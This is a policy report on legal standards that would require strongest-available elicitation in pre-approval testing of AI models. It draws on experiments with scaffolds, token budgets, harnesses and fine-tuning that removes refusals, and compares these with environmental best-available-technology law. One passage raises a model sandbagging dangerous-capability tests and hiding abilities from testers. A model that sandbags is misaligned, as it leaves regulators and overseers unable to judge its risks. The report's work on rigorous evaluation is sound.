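# Best-available-elicitation standards for testing AI models before approval

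## What would such a standard require, and why is it proposed?

Developers of advanced AI models test them before release for capabilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. Several US bills and policy proposals would make release depend on a public authority's judgment of such tests. But a test score depends on the tester's methods as well as the model, and weak methods can make a capable model look harmless. A best-available-elicitation standard is a legal duty to test with the strongest methods available on a stated date. The name is modeled on the "best available technology" rules in environmental law, which base limits on what the best accessible methods achieve.

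Two results from 2024 show the problem. CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) from Meta, includes tasks in which a model must exploit buffer overflows, software flaws that often let an attacker take control of a program. GPT-4 Turbo, then among OpenAI's strongest models, at first exploited 5% of them. Researchers at Google later ran the same model inside Project Naptime, software that gives a model the kinds of tools human security researchers use. It then exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt and 100% when it had several. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, use these figures as their main illustration of how far a test can fall short. GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, but the comparison still holds because the model itself did not change between the two tests.

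If a regulator had refused approval to any model able to exploit half of those flaws, GPT-4 Turbo would have passed on the original result and failed on the later one. This limit is a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous capability at which a regulator refuses approval or demands extra safeguards.

The work that made the difference is called elicitation, which means prompting, tool-building or further training that brings out what a model can do so that a tester can measure it. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's testing body, the AI Security Institute, gives examples. A tester may write prompts that push the model to plan or to split up a task, give it a command line or internet access, collect several answers and keep the best, or set several copies of the model to criticise one another. Project Naptime is a scaffold (sometimes called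 a harness), meaning software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. The extra attempts use inference compute, the computing a model uses while answering, whether for longer reasoning or for more tries.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a chosen set of examples or tasks, which changes its weights, the numbers set during its original training. The institute's examples leave out fine-tuning, while Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded research on AI testing, groups it with scaffolds, tools and prompting. A law would have to specify whether fine-tuning is required, because a duty only to prompt the model is much lighter than a duty to retrain it as well. Testers also have to keep refusals out of the score. Developers train most released models to decline dangerous requests, and a refusal looks the same as an inability on a score sheet,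 so testers often ask for a helpful-only model, a version without the training to refuse.

The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a test recorded and the score that better elicitation of the same model would reach. For GPT-4 Turbo on buffer overflows, the original test left a gap of 95 percentage points, which nobody could have known until a later test scored higher. The size of the gap also depends partly on a judgement about which danger is being assessed. An attacker who sees at once whether a break-in has worked loses little by trying again, so the later score of 100% is the relevant one. But someone following a faulty recipe for a pathogen may never learn which of ten attempts was the right one.

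### Approval and notification

In pre-approval testing, a developer may not release a model until a regulator has accepted the test results. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed plan for such a regime, modeled on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft. A developer would need permission before starting a training run above some large compute threshold. The permission would cover the model's details, a timeline, estimates of how its capabilities will grow, and the agreed safety and security measures. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for legal release, and the developer would plan experiments to meet each one. After training, the experiments would be run and the results checked against the list. If the model met every requirement, the regulator would issue a document stating the conditions of lawful release and the safety measures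 that must continue afterwards.

The developer decides how to elicit the model's capabilities when planning the experiments, but also benefits if the model scores low. *Certified Safe* lists creating reliable experiments as one of the five major challenges for its scheme.

Under notification, by contrast, the developer tests its own model by its own methods, reports the findings to an authority or the public, and releases the model. The authority may be able to punish a false or missing report, but the developer does not need its consent to release. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) treats the two as separate building blocks. Registration and reporting show a regulator what developers are doing, while licensing is one way to make them comply with safety standards. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, belongs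 on the reporting side, as its title suggests. A year after it passed, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) examined how California should implement it. Weak elicitation misinforms the authority in a notification system, while in an approval system it becomes the legal basis on which an official approves a dangerous model for sale.

Several American proposals fall between the two. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced that December, would have had a government office design the test. The developer would run it and send in the results. An official could then open a review, to be finished within 90 days, and could prohibit the release. That amounts to notice plus a veto, since the official need not review every model. The test would need one component to assess whether the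 model raises chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks above what a person could do without it, and another to assess features such as training data and weights. Neither component concerns how hard the developer must work to bring out a capability.

Anthropic's draft bill of 2026 is similar. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, developers would have to test their models, publish the findings and admit independent evaluators, and the government could block a model that imminently risks killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over a billion dollars of damage. In a letter to California's governor that October, the company wanted the government to go to court for such a block, according to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI models*. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance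 Framework for Frontier AI* describes Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of the same month, under which independent auditors would verify that a developer meets federal safeguards before a covered model is released.

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026, comes closest to requiring approval. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to the model and information on its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days for its review, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model. Because government testers would examine the model, a duty of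 best available elicitation would bind the NSA as much as the developer, and the elicitation would have to take two months at most.

The system American developers face in practice is harder to classify. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced voluntary testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and by then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, as Carvao reports in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*. An executive order of 2 June provides for up to 30 days of voluntary government access and, by MeriTalk's account, expressly authorises no mandatory licensing. Yet Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, regards the result as de facto licensing, under a framework that the administration had still not published in mid-October.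 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, claims in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria. The libertarian Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* also criticises the lack of thresholds, from a very different political starting point. If these critics are right, the United States has a form of approval in which outsiders cannot tell how well the government's testers elicit models' capabilities. Congress may yet write clearer rules. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a rewrite of the pending FRONTIER Act and the Democratic majorities due to take over both chambers in January.

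### Why a passed test gives only a lower bound

A model passes a test for a dangerous capability by failing at the task. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that completing the task proves the model can do it, but failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the tester did not bring it out. They hold that no principled method exists for telling these apart. More fine-tuning, a better scaffold or a new way of working with the model might turn the failure into a success. A model may also have most of the component skills for a dangerous task and pick up the rest from material in a user's prompt, which makes a narrow failure especially hard to interpret. They conclude that tests can establish lower bounds on capability but never upper bounds, and that more thorough testing of the present kind will not change this.

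The same point in symbols, leaving chance variation aside: let *s* be the score that a tester recorded, *B* the highest score that any method available on the test date would reach with the same model, and *C* the highest score that any method at all could ever reach. Then

*s* ≤ *B* ≤ *C*.

A test produces a score, *s*. A best-available-elicitation standard tries to raise *s* to *B*, the score the model would get with the best available elicitation methods. It cannot reduce the gap between *B* and the model's full capability, *C*, and nobody knows how large that gap is.

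This is a strong argument against treating a passed test as proof of safety, but a weaker one against treating it as evidence. Barnett and Thiergart write that a failure to elicit a capability is not strong evidence of its absence "on its own". A failure after months of work by a skilled team, with fine-tuning and a large computing budget, is surely stronger evidence than a failure after one afternoon of prompting. Open Philanthropy asks for something similar: tests that aim at reliable upper bounds "within available budgets". Such a bound holds for anyone with no better methods and no more money than the testers had.

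To assess the risk of misuse by people, testers may need to find only what an attacker could draw out of a model, not its full potential. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers who reliably outdo the attackers could in principle assess this risk. The AI Security Institute takes a similar approach when it relates elicitation to types of attacker, who differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. Testers can have advantages that outsiders lack, such as access to a helpful-only model or permission to fine-tune. They lose these advantages if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them, and testers who can outdo amateurs may still fall short of a state with large resources. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that existing tests missed important threats or under-elicited the models. They also thought that later models might need less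 scaffolding, which would make elicitation easier, but called this very uncertain.

The bound is much less useful against a model that acts on its own in ways its developer did not intend. Such a model might use abilities that no human tester had found, or it might sandbag, meaning deliberately underperform on the test. Fine-tuning can counter sandbagging where people have examples of the right answers to train on, as with known security flaws, but nobody can supply examples of an attack that no human has thought of. The case for a best-available-elicitation standard is therefore stronger for misuse than for loss of control, and an approval based on it should carry less weight on loss of control.

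An approval therefore certifies the model together with the methods used to test it. A finding that a model stayed below the threshold means that it did so when particular testers used particular prompts, tools and amounts of computing power. Two developers with equally capable models can report very different scores, with the more thorough tester reporting the more alarming ones. Without a common standard, an approval system would penalise that developer for testing thoroughly. An approval can also go out of date even if the model doesn't change. Anderljung and colleagues accordingly want developers to repeat their risk assessments when significant new information about a model's capabilities emerges after release, and they mention new enhancement techniques as one reason the assessed risk may change.

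### The proposal and its nearest relatives

Under the proposed standard, a regulator would accept a test result as grounds for approval only if the testers used the strongest elicitation methods available on a stated date.

Putting this into law means defining "best" and "available", and neither word has a settled meaning in AI testing. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) quotes a European Commission request to standards bodies that defines a related term, "state of the art", as accepted good practice, which need not include research still at the experimental stage. Many elicitation methods start out as such research. Compliance is also difficult to audit because, as Barnett and Thiergart note, a low score from a half-hearted test looks just like a low score from a weak model. Keeping the standard current is difficult too, because each improvement in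 method raises the requirements for new applications and casts some doubt on old approvals. Open Philanthropy lists as an open question which advances should trigger a fresh test of a model already in use.

No author or public body seems to have proposed a best-available-elicitation standard under that name or a similar one. The closest proposal in the research literature comes from an earlier paper by the same two researchers. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulation should require developers to identify and justify the assumptions behind their tests, including the assumption that elicitation was adequate. Under that rule, a developer would have to argue that its elicitation was good enough. Under a best-available standard, it would have to match an external reference level, which is easier to enforce if somebody can establish that level. Barnett and Thiergart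 add that many of the assumptions cannot currently be justified well, and a regulator who accepted this might approve very little.

The closest legislative proposal is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy whose protocols must "match or exceed" the jailbreaking techniques that officials expect in the real world. The red teams (testers who play the attacker) would have to be as expert as sophisticated malicious actors. Jailbreaking means getting a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, so the clause covers only part of elicitation. The clause also bases the required strength of testing on likely attackers rather than on the best known method, as a best-available standard would. A developer that deployed a model without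 taking part in the programme would face a fine of at least a million dollars a day, but deployment would not depend on passing the tests.

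## How much do prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning change a test result?

A legal duty to use the strongest elicitation methods is worth having only if those methods can move a score across a capability threshold. In published experiments, they sometimes move the score well past a threshold and sometimes barely change the score. The effect depends heavily on the task and the model as well as the method.

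### Gains expressed as training compute

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to compare the methods. Five extra points on a mathematics test may be a larger or smaller improvement than five extra points on a factual quiz, so they measured each improvement by how much more computing power a developer would have needed in training to match it.

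Suppose a developer trained a model with an amount of compute *C*. The tester measures its score without the method and then with it, and estimates the compute *C′* that a model would need to reach the higher score without the method. Then

compute-equivalent gain = *C′* / *C*.

Toolformer, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters (weights), illustrates the conversion. Its developers fine-tuned it to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. It then outscored GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain (*C′*/*C*) is above 20. The fine-tuning took only about 0.1% of the compute used in the original training. On question-answering tests, however, the largest model that Toolformer beat had taken about 7 times its compute,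 so the data support only a gain above 7 on those tests.

Most methods in the survey had a gain above 5, and some had one above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Putting a few solved examples into the prompt gave a gain above 26 on one language benchmark. This needed no training, but the longer prompts made each answer 5 to 50 times more expensive to run.

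Davidson and colleagues took these figures from other people's papers and had little confidence in any single estimate. A gain of 20 on arithmetic does not make a model as good overall as one trained with 20 times the compute. The survey covers models from GPT-3's generation. Developers have since begun routinely training models to reason at length and use tools, so some of what counted as elicitation in 2023 is now part of the product.

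### Prompting

A prompt can raise a score by making the task clear, giving examples, or letting the model write out its reasoning before it answers. Sometimes it does so by removing an obstacle that the test created. Glazunov and Brand (2024), who built Project Naptime at Google, found several such obstacles in CyberSecEval 2. Its prompt gave the model a whole source file and required a single string in a fixed format, with no reasoning allowed. The prompt also left out the fact that the program had a flaw to exploit.

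At first, Glazunov and Brand's own prompt didn't mention the flaw either. They then added one sentence telling the model to find a vulnerability and exploit it to get the full score. The score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, with 20 attempts at each task both times. Adding the sentence took almost no effort. Any real attacker would have told the model what to do, so the lower score was of little use for judging the risk.

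### Tools and scaffolds

Tools let a model check things it would otherwise have to guess. In Naptime, the model could browse the target program's code, run its own Python scripts and watch the target run in a debugger, taking up to 16 steps in each attempt. Naptime then checked automatically whether the attack had worked.

GPT-4 Turbo's perfect score on buffer overflows came from tools and repeated attempts together. Glazunov and Brand also ran the original prompt many times, so readers can see how much each contributed. The table gives average scores from their own runs, before they added the extra sentence.

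| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

Given twenty attempts with the original prompt, GPT-4 Turbo scored only 0.20, and all its successes were partial solutions worth half marks. With tools, it scored 0.71 in one attempt. But the same tools barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo. Glazunov and Brand think that smaller models struggle to make a long series of tool calls without a mistake, and that the missing sentence in the prompt also held them back.

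Stronger elicitation can also produce scores that are too high. On a second group of tasks, in which the model had to crash a program, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16 in Meta's paper and 0.76 with Naptime and 20 attempts. Glazunov and Brand then noticed that many of the programs had an easy way to crash that the test's designers had not intended. With this shortcut removed, the model's Naptime score fell to 0.55. The original prompt, given 20 attempts and a more sensitive crash detector, scored 0.32 on the corrected tasks. The fair estimate of the scaffold's effect is therefore 23 percentage points, much less than the 60 suggested by the first comparison. A regulator who wants high scores would still need somebody to check the successful attempts for unintended shortcuts.

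Scaffolds can also make a very large difference to new models' scores. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, and a model's score depends on how few moves it needs compared with people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) traced the low scores of its model GPT-5.6 Sol partly to the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. OpenAI then used two settings from its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one, called compaction, that summarises old history. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

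The September result for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model, was more dramatic. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, published two scores on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% for $26,098 on the Standard harness, which gives every company's models the same minimal interface and lets them carry forward written notes. It scored 99.9% for $18,817 on the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction.

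The two headline scores come from different reasoning-effort settings, but the gap between harnesses is just as clear when the setting is the same. At "high" effort, Astra scored 54.8% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. At "none", it scored 35.2% and 96.7%. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every setting, so stronger elicitation does not always cost more.

ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it allows a like-for-like comparison between companies. This helps with ranking models, but it is a poor reason to rely on the Standard harness when deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, since OpenAI's paying customers can turn on the same two settings. The two kinds of score are also easy to mix up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that TNW's earlier coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's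 7.8%, when it should have compared the two models' Standard harness scores, 62.7% and 7.8%. A regulator could make the same mistake when comparing a new application with an old approval.

OpenAI had a good reason to look for the fault, because low scores on a famous benchmark were embarrassing, but a developer seeking approval would have no good reason to look for one.

### Inference compute and repeated attempts

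A model can use extra compute to make one long attempt, with time to check its work and recover from mistakes, or several separate attempts, only one of which has to succeed. Testers usually measure this compute in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes.

In early 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the testing company Irregular raised the usual token limits on cyber tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of that size takes twice as many additional tokens as the last. With a 50-million-token limit, runs cost around $10 on average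 and less than $60 at most. AISI notes that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could be enough to cross a capability threshold.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect as a time horizon, which here means the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. When the token budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million, the best models' horizon on cyber tasks rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is less certain than the 2-hour one because it seems to come from extending a fitted curve past the data. AISI says elsewhere that the longest task in this suite is 12 hours long. Firmer evidence comes from The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a computer network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million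 tokens.

A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first because they use far more tokens. AISI estimates that a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person one minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the longest tasks are often the ones that matter most.

Extra compute helps much less in some other fields. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models more tokens than testers normally allow on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, a budget more than 600 times the usual one added only 0.3 percentage points. Nearly doubling an already large budget on SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark, also added 0.3 points. Gains were larger on FrontierMath, a set of very hard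 mathematics problems, where going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge across many subjects, the gain was similar, at 11.9 points between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. These two gains differed widely between models, and the mathematics result is based on only 12 problems.

McFadyen and colleagues suggest that compute helps most when the model can use it to search, revise and check its answers. A model can run a program to see whether it works, but it has no comparable way to check medical advice. If they are right, requiring the largest possible budget on every test would waste a lot of money.

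Feedback also changes the result. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 25.2 percentage points when the software told the model whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it did not. Even 9.3 points is a generous estimate, because the researchers counted a task as solved if any submission was correct, whereas in real use somebody would have to recognise the correct answer among the wrong ones. A safety test should therefore include such feedback only where a real attacker would get it.

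Test results also depend on how testers divide the compute. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones with the same total budget. Splitting the budget raised the average success rate from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath.

*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, introduced a benchmark of 68 mathematical conjectures that were open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It gets one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and four other leading models solved none. The run cost roughly $20,000, which gives a rough idea of what extra attempts at much harder work would cost.

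Epoch AI then made further attempts with the same model, some with larger budgets and different agent software. Across all attempts, Astra solved 5 of the 68 problems at a total cost of more than $220,000. No solution cost more than $1,400, so nearly all the money was spent on failed attempts. Astra solved two of the five problems on only one attempt in three, so a single attempt at either could easily have failed even with a large budget.

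*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, shows how much a test result can depend on the spending limit. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices when the benchmark was run, so the software used an older model's rates, which were about half as high. Attempts that failed at the nominal $300 limit had actually cost between $545 and $572. After recalculating the costs, they excluded one solution because it had cost $405. The official run would have produced three solutions instead of two if the limit had been about $550. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that the extra attempts were unsystematic. Budgets, software and the number of attempts all varied, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the increase from two solutions to five.

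By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions came from a collection of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. But the count includes solutions by anyone, using any model or none, so it is weak evidence of how much better Epoch could have made Astra perform.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can raise a score by ending the model's refusals, giving it practice at the kind of task in the test, or improving its use of a tool such as a web browser. A developer that publishes a model's weights has more reason to test the effect of fine-tuning, because anyone with enough money and skill can then fine-tune the model themselves.

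OpenAI ran such a test in 2025 before it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who has strong technical skills, suitable training data and a computing budget of perhaps millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI first trained a version of the model that almost never refused, and its general abilities stayed intact. It then used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, to make the model as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

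After the extra training, scores rose substantially on many of the biology tests. The largest increase was on written questions about biological threats, where the released model scored zero because it refused to answer and the retrained model scored above the human experts. The retrained model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though Wallace and colleagues had built training data for that skill.

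OpenAI also wanted to know whether the fine-tuned model would cross the company's own capability threshold. It compared the model with OpenAI o3, which it had already judged to be below its "High" level of biological risk. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the rest. On outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the two were about equal. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that an internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached High in either biology or cybersecurity.

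The strongest method available to OpenAI raised the scores a great deal but did not change the decision. This is reassuring about one model from 2025, although the company was judging its own product. The work is also a fairly good example of what a best-available-elicitation standard might require, because the researchers used OpenAI's most effective internal training techniques and stated the attacker's resources in advance. Letting several copies of the model vote on an answer did not improve scores on two of the biology tests, and in cybersecurity the researchers found that scaffolds and simpler fine-tuning on examples helped very little.

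### Is the gap shrinking?

Models now come with much of the reasoning and tool use that testers used to add. Barnett and Thiergart tentatively guessed in 2024 that later models would need less scaffolding, and some evidence supports this. McFadyen and colleagues found that on all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting their compute across ten attempts. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten attempts than with a single long one. Newer models also tended to gain less from resubmitting answers on two of the benchmarks, apparently because they got more right the first time. Adamczewski and Bloom report that giving a basic agent extra memory features, helper agents and a library of mathematics papers made no difference on a related set of conjectures.

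Longer attempts, by contrast, help newer models more than older ones. According to AISI, a larger token budget rarely changed the results of cyber tests before November 2025 because models soon got stuck. For models released over the past year, the trend in cyber time horizons is about 60% steeper when AISI measures it with 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. A tester who kept the budget fixed would therefore underestimate each new generation by more than the last.

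Astra did not need an elaborate scaffold to reach 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, but it did need one that preserved its earlier reasoning. For current models, good elicitation may depend less on clever additions than on avoiding a test setup that severely limits the model. Developers know best which setup their models need, so an outside tester with a standard harness may get worse results than an ordinary customer would.

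The gap now seems to come from long budgets and the handling of memory rather than from prompts and repeated short attempts. There is no good evidence that it is closing in cybersecurity, and the published data for biology are too sparse to show a trend. The evidence that the gap has changed is also limited. McFadyen and colleagues' comparison of generations covers six models from two companies, and because they work at AISI and reuse some of its cyber data, their results are not an independent check on the institute's other reports. The gap can also appear to shrink because a test has become too easy. Two recent models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, already solve nearly all the longest tasks in AISI's cyber suite with 2.5 million tokens, which leaves little room for better elicitation to raise their scores.

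### Drawing out a capability and teaching a new one

Some of these gains may come from abilities that the model did not have before the tester started work. A developer could fairly object to failing a test because of skills that the tester had added to the model. The AI Security Institute describes elicitation as unlocking or enhancing "latent" abilities, and the word "enhancing" leaves it unclear where existing abilities end and new ones begin.

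One possible rule is that a method draws out an existing capability, rather than adding a new one, if it leaves the weights unchanged. This rule works well for a larger token budget, which only gives the model more time. It works less well for tools, because when Toolformer looks up a fact with a search engine, the fact comes from outside the model. ARC Prize similarly treats the results of an experiment in which Astra could write and run its own code as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

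Testing a weaker model with the same scaffold can help show whether an ability comes from the model or the scaffold. Naptime gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo the same debugger and code browser, but GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 0.04 on its first attempt, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.71. If the scaffold had contained the skill of exploiting software flaws, both models should have done well, so most of GPT-4 Turbo's ability must have come from the model itself. Evaluators could run a similar control for fine-tuning by giving the same training to a model known to lack the skill. If that model caught up, the training probably taught it the skill.

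Fine-tuning is the hardest case to interpret because it can add new abilities as well as draw out existing ones. Training a model to stop refusing clearly draws out existing abilities. In OpenAI's study, Wallace and colleagues partly isolated this effect by also testing a version trained only to stop refusing. Of the four biology tests OpenAI ran itself, the model had originally refused many questions only on the one about threats. Gains on the other three must have had another cause, and Wallace and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to greater biological capability. But their training combined new biology data with practice at web browsing, so readers cannot tell from the scores whether the model learned new biology, became better at looking things up, or began to use knowledge it already had.

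If fine-tuning with 0.1% of the original training compute produces a large gain, the model probably had most of the ability already, but a small amount of the right data can also supply a missing fact. Experiments in which researchers hide a known ability and then try to recover it avoid this problem, because the researchers know beforehand that the model has the ability.

For misuse, it may matter less whether fine-tuning revealed a skill or created one, because an attacker who can afford to fine-tune a stolen or published model has no reason to care which happened. A regulator still needs to limit the fine-tuning used in a test, since with unlimited data and money a tester could eventually teach almost any model something dangerous. Wallace and colleagues set their limit by describing what the attacker could afford, so they didn't have to decide what the model already knew.

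## How do best-available-technology rules work in environmental law?

Wallace and colleagues chose how hard to push OpenAI's model by describing the resources an attacker could have. Environmental regulators have long had to make a similar choice about how much to demand of a company when nobody knows exactly how much is enough. They often base their demands on what the best companies already achieve.

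A best-available-technology (BAT) rule bases a pollution limit on what excellent equipment can achieve, so the regulator can set the limit without knowing what level of pollution is safe. Suppose a regulator wants to limit the mercury that factories release into a river. Under a BAT rule, the regulator finds a factory with excellent treatment equipment, measures the mercury that still comes out of its pipe, and requires similar factories to match that result. The regulator has to know what the equipment can do and what it costs. The alternative is to work out how much mercury the river can carry before its fish become unsafe to eat, then divide that amount among the factories upstream. Each step needs science that may not exist, and factory owners can contest all of it in court.

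Best-available-technology rules usually leave the choice of equipment to the factory. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on water pollution, it picks a model technology and calculates a numerical limit from it, which a factory may meet by any means. An inspector can check compliance by sampling the water at the outlet.

Cost has been part of the idea from early on. Britain's Salmon Fishery Act of 1861 spared a polluter from penalties if he proved that he had used the "best practicable means, within a reasonable cost" to make his waste harmless. Modern American and European rules differ a good deal in how far cost may weaken the requirement.

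### The Clean Water Act's graded standards

The Clean Water Act of 1972 bans factories from discharging any pollutant into American waters unless they comply with its limits. Under the U.S. Code, existing factories had to meet a first set of limits by July 1977 and a second set by March 1989. How strict the limits are depends on the pollutant and on whether the factory is new.

| Standard | Where it applies | Benchmark | Role of cost |
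|---|---|---|---|
| Best practicable control technology | Existing factories, first stage | Average of the best existing factories | EPA compares total cost with the benefits |
| Best conventional pollutant control technology | Existing factories, ordinary pollutants such as suspended solids | Best conventional controls | EPA asks whether the cost is reasonable for the benefits, and compares it with the cost at public sewage works |
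| Best available technology economically achievable | Existing factories, toxic and other less ordinary pollutants | The single best-performing factory | EPA considers the cost, without weighing it against the benefits |
| Best available demonstrated control technology | New factories | Greatest reduction achievable | EPA takes the cost into account |

Under the "best practicable" standard, EPA can reject expensive equipment because it would remove too little pollution for the money. Under the "best available" standard, the main cost consideration is whether the industry as a whole can afford the equipment, so EPA can base the limit on an expensive method with modest benefits.

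"Best" still leaves room for judgement. Under the U.S. Code, EPA must also consider the age of a factory's equipment, the engineering difficulties, energy use and anything else it thinks appropriate, and the courts give it considerable discretion in weighing these factors. An individual factory can ask for a weaker limit if it shows that it would be using technology as fully as it can afford and still making reasonable progress. But EPA must ban a discharge if it finds that an industry can eliminate the discharge at an affordable cost.

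For new factories, the U.S. Code's *National standards of performance* add the word "demonstrated". A new factory can build good controls into its design, so the law can reasonably require more of it, but only if the requirement is based on technology that someone has shown to work.

Congress expected all these limits to tighten as equipment improved. The U.S. Code requires EPA to revise the standards for new factories "as technology and alternatives change" and to review its BAT limits at least every five years. But EPA has to revise a BAT limit only "if appropriate", and in practice some limits have lasted for decades.

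### What happens when the standard falls behind

Steam power plants show how long this can take. EPA estimated that they accounted for about 30% of the toxic pollution that regulated industries discharged into American surface waters. The agency set limits for them in 1974, 1977 and 1982, using ponds where solids settle out of the wastewater as the model technology. These ponds remove little of the dissolved metals, such as selenium, because dissolved metals don't sink.

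EPA began a new study of the industry in 2005. It proposed new limits in June 2013, received more than 200,000 comments and issued the final rule in November 2015. The rule replaced limits that were 33 years old.

Even then the agency left two gaps. It required modern treatment for five of the six kinds of wastewater in the rule but kept ponds for the sixth, leachate, which is liquid that has seeped through a landfill or out of a pond. It also kept ponds for "legacy" wastewater, which a power station had produced before its compliance date. That date could be as late as the end of 2023. Environmental groups sued. According to Justia's *Southwestern Electric Power Co. v. EPA* (2019), a summary of the case, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit struck down both parts. The judges found the legacy limit arbitrary because EPA had set its "best available" standard equal to the outdated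 "best practicable" one. They found that the leachate rule had conflated the same two standards, which the Act does not permit.

EPA's own statements weakened its case the most. In the same rule, it had described ponds as largely ineffective against toxic pollutants and had rejected them for newly produced wastewater of the same kinds. It had also acknowledged that several power stations were already treating mixed wastewater with chemicals. EPA argued that it lacked data on how newer methods would perform on old wastewater from several sources. The court replied that EPA had more than thirty years of data showing that ponds performed poorly.

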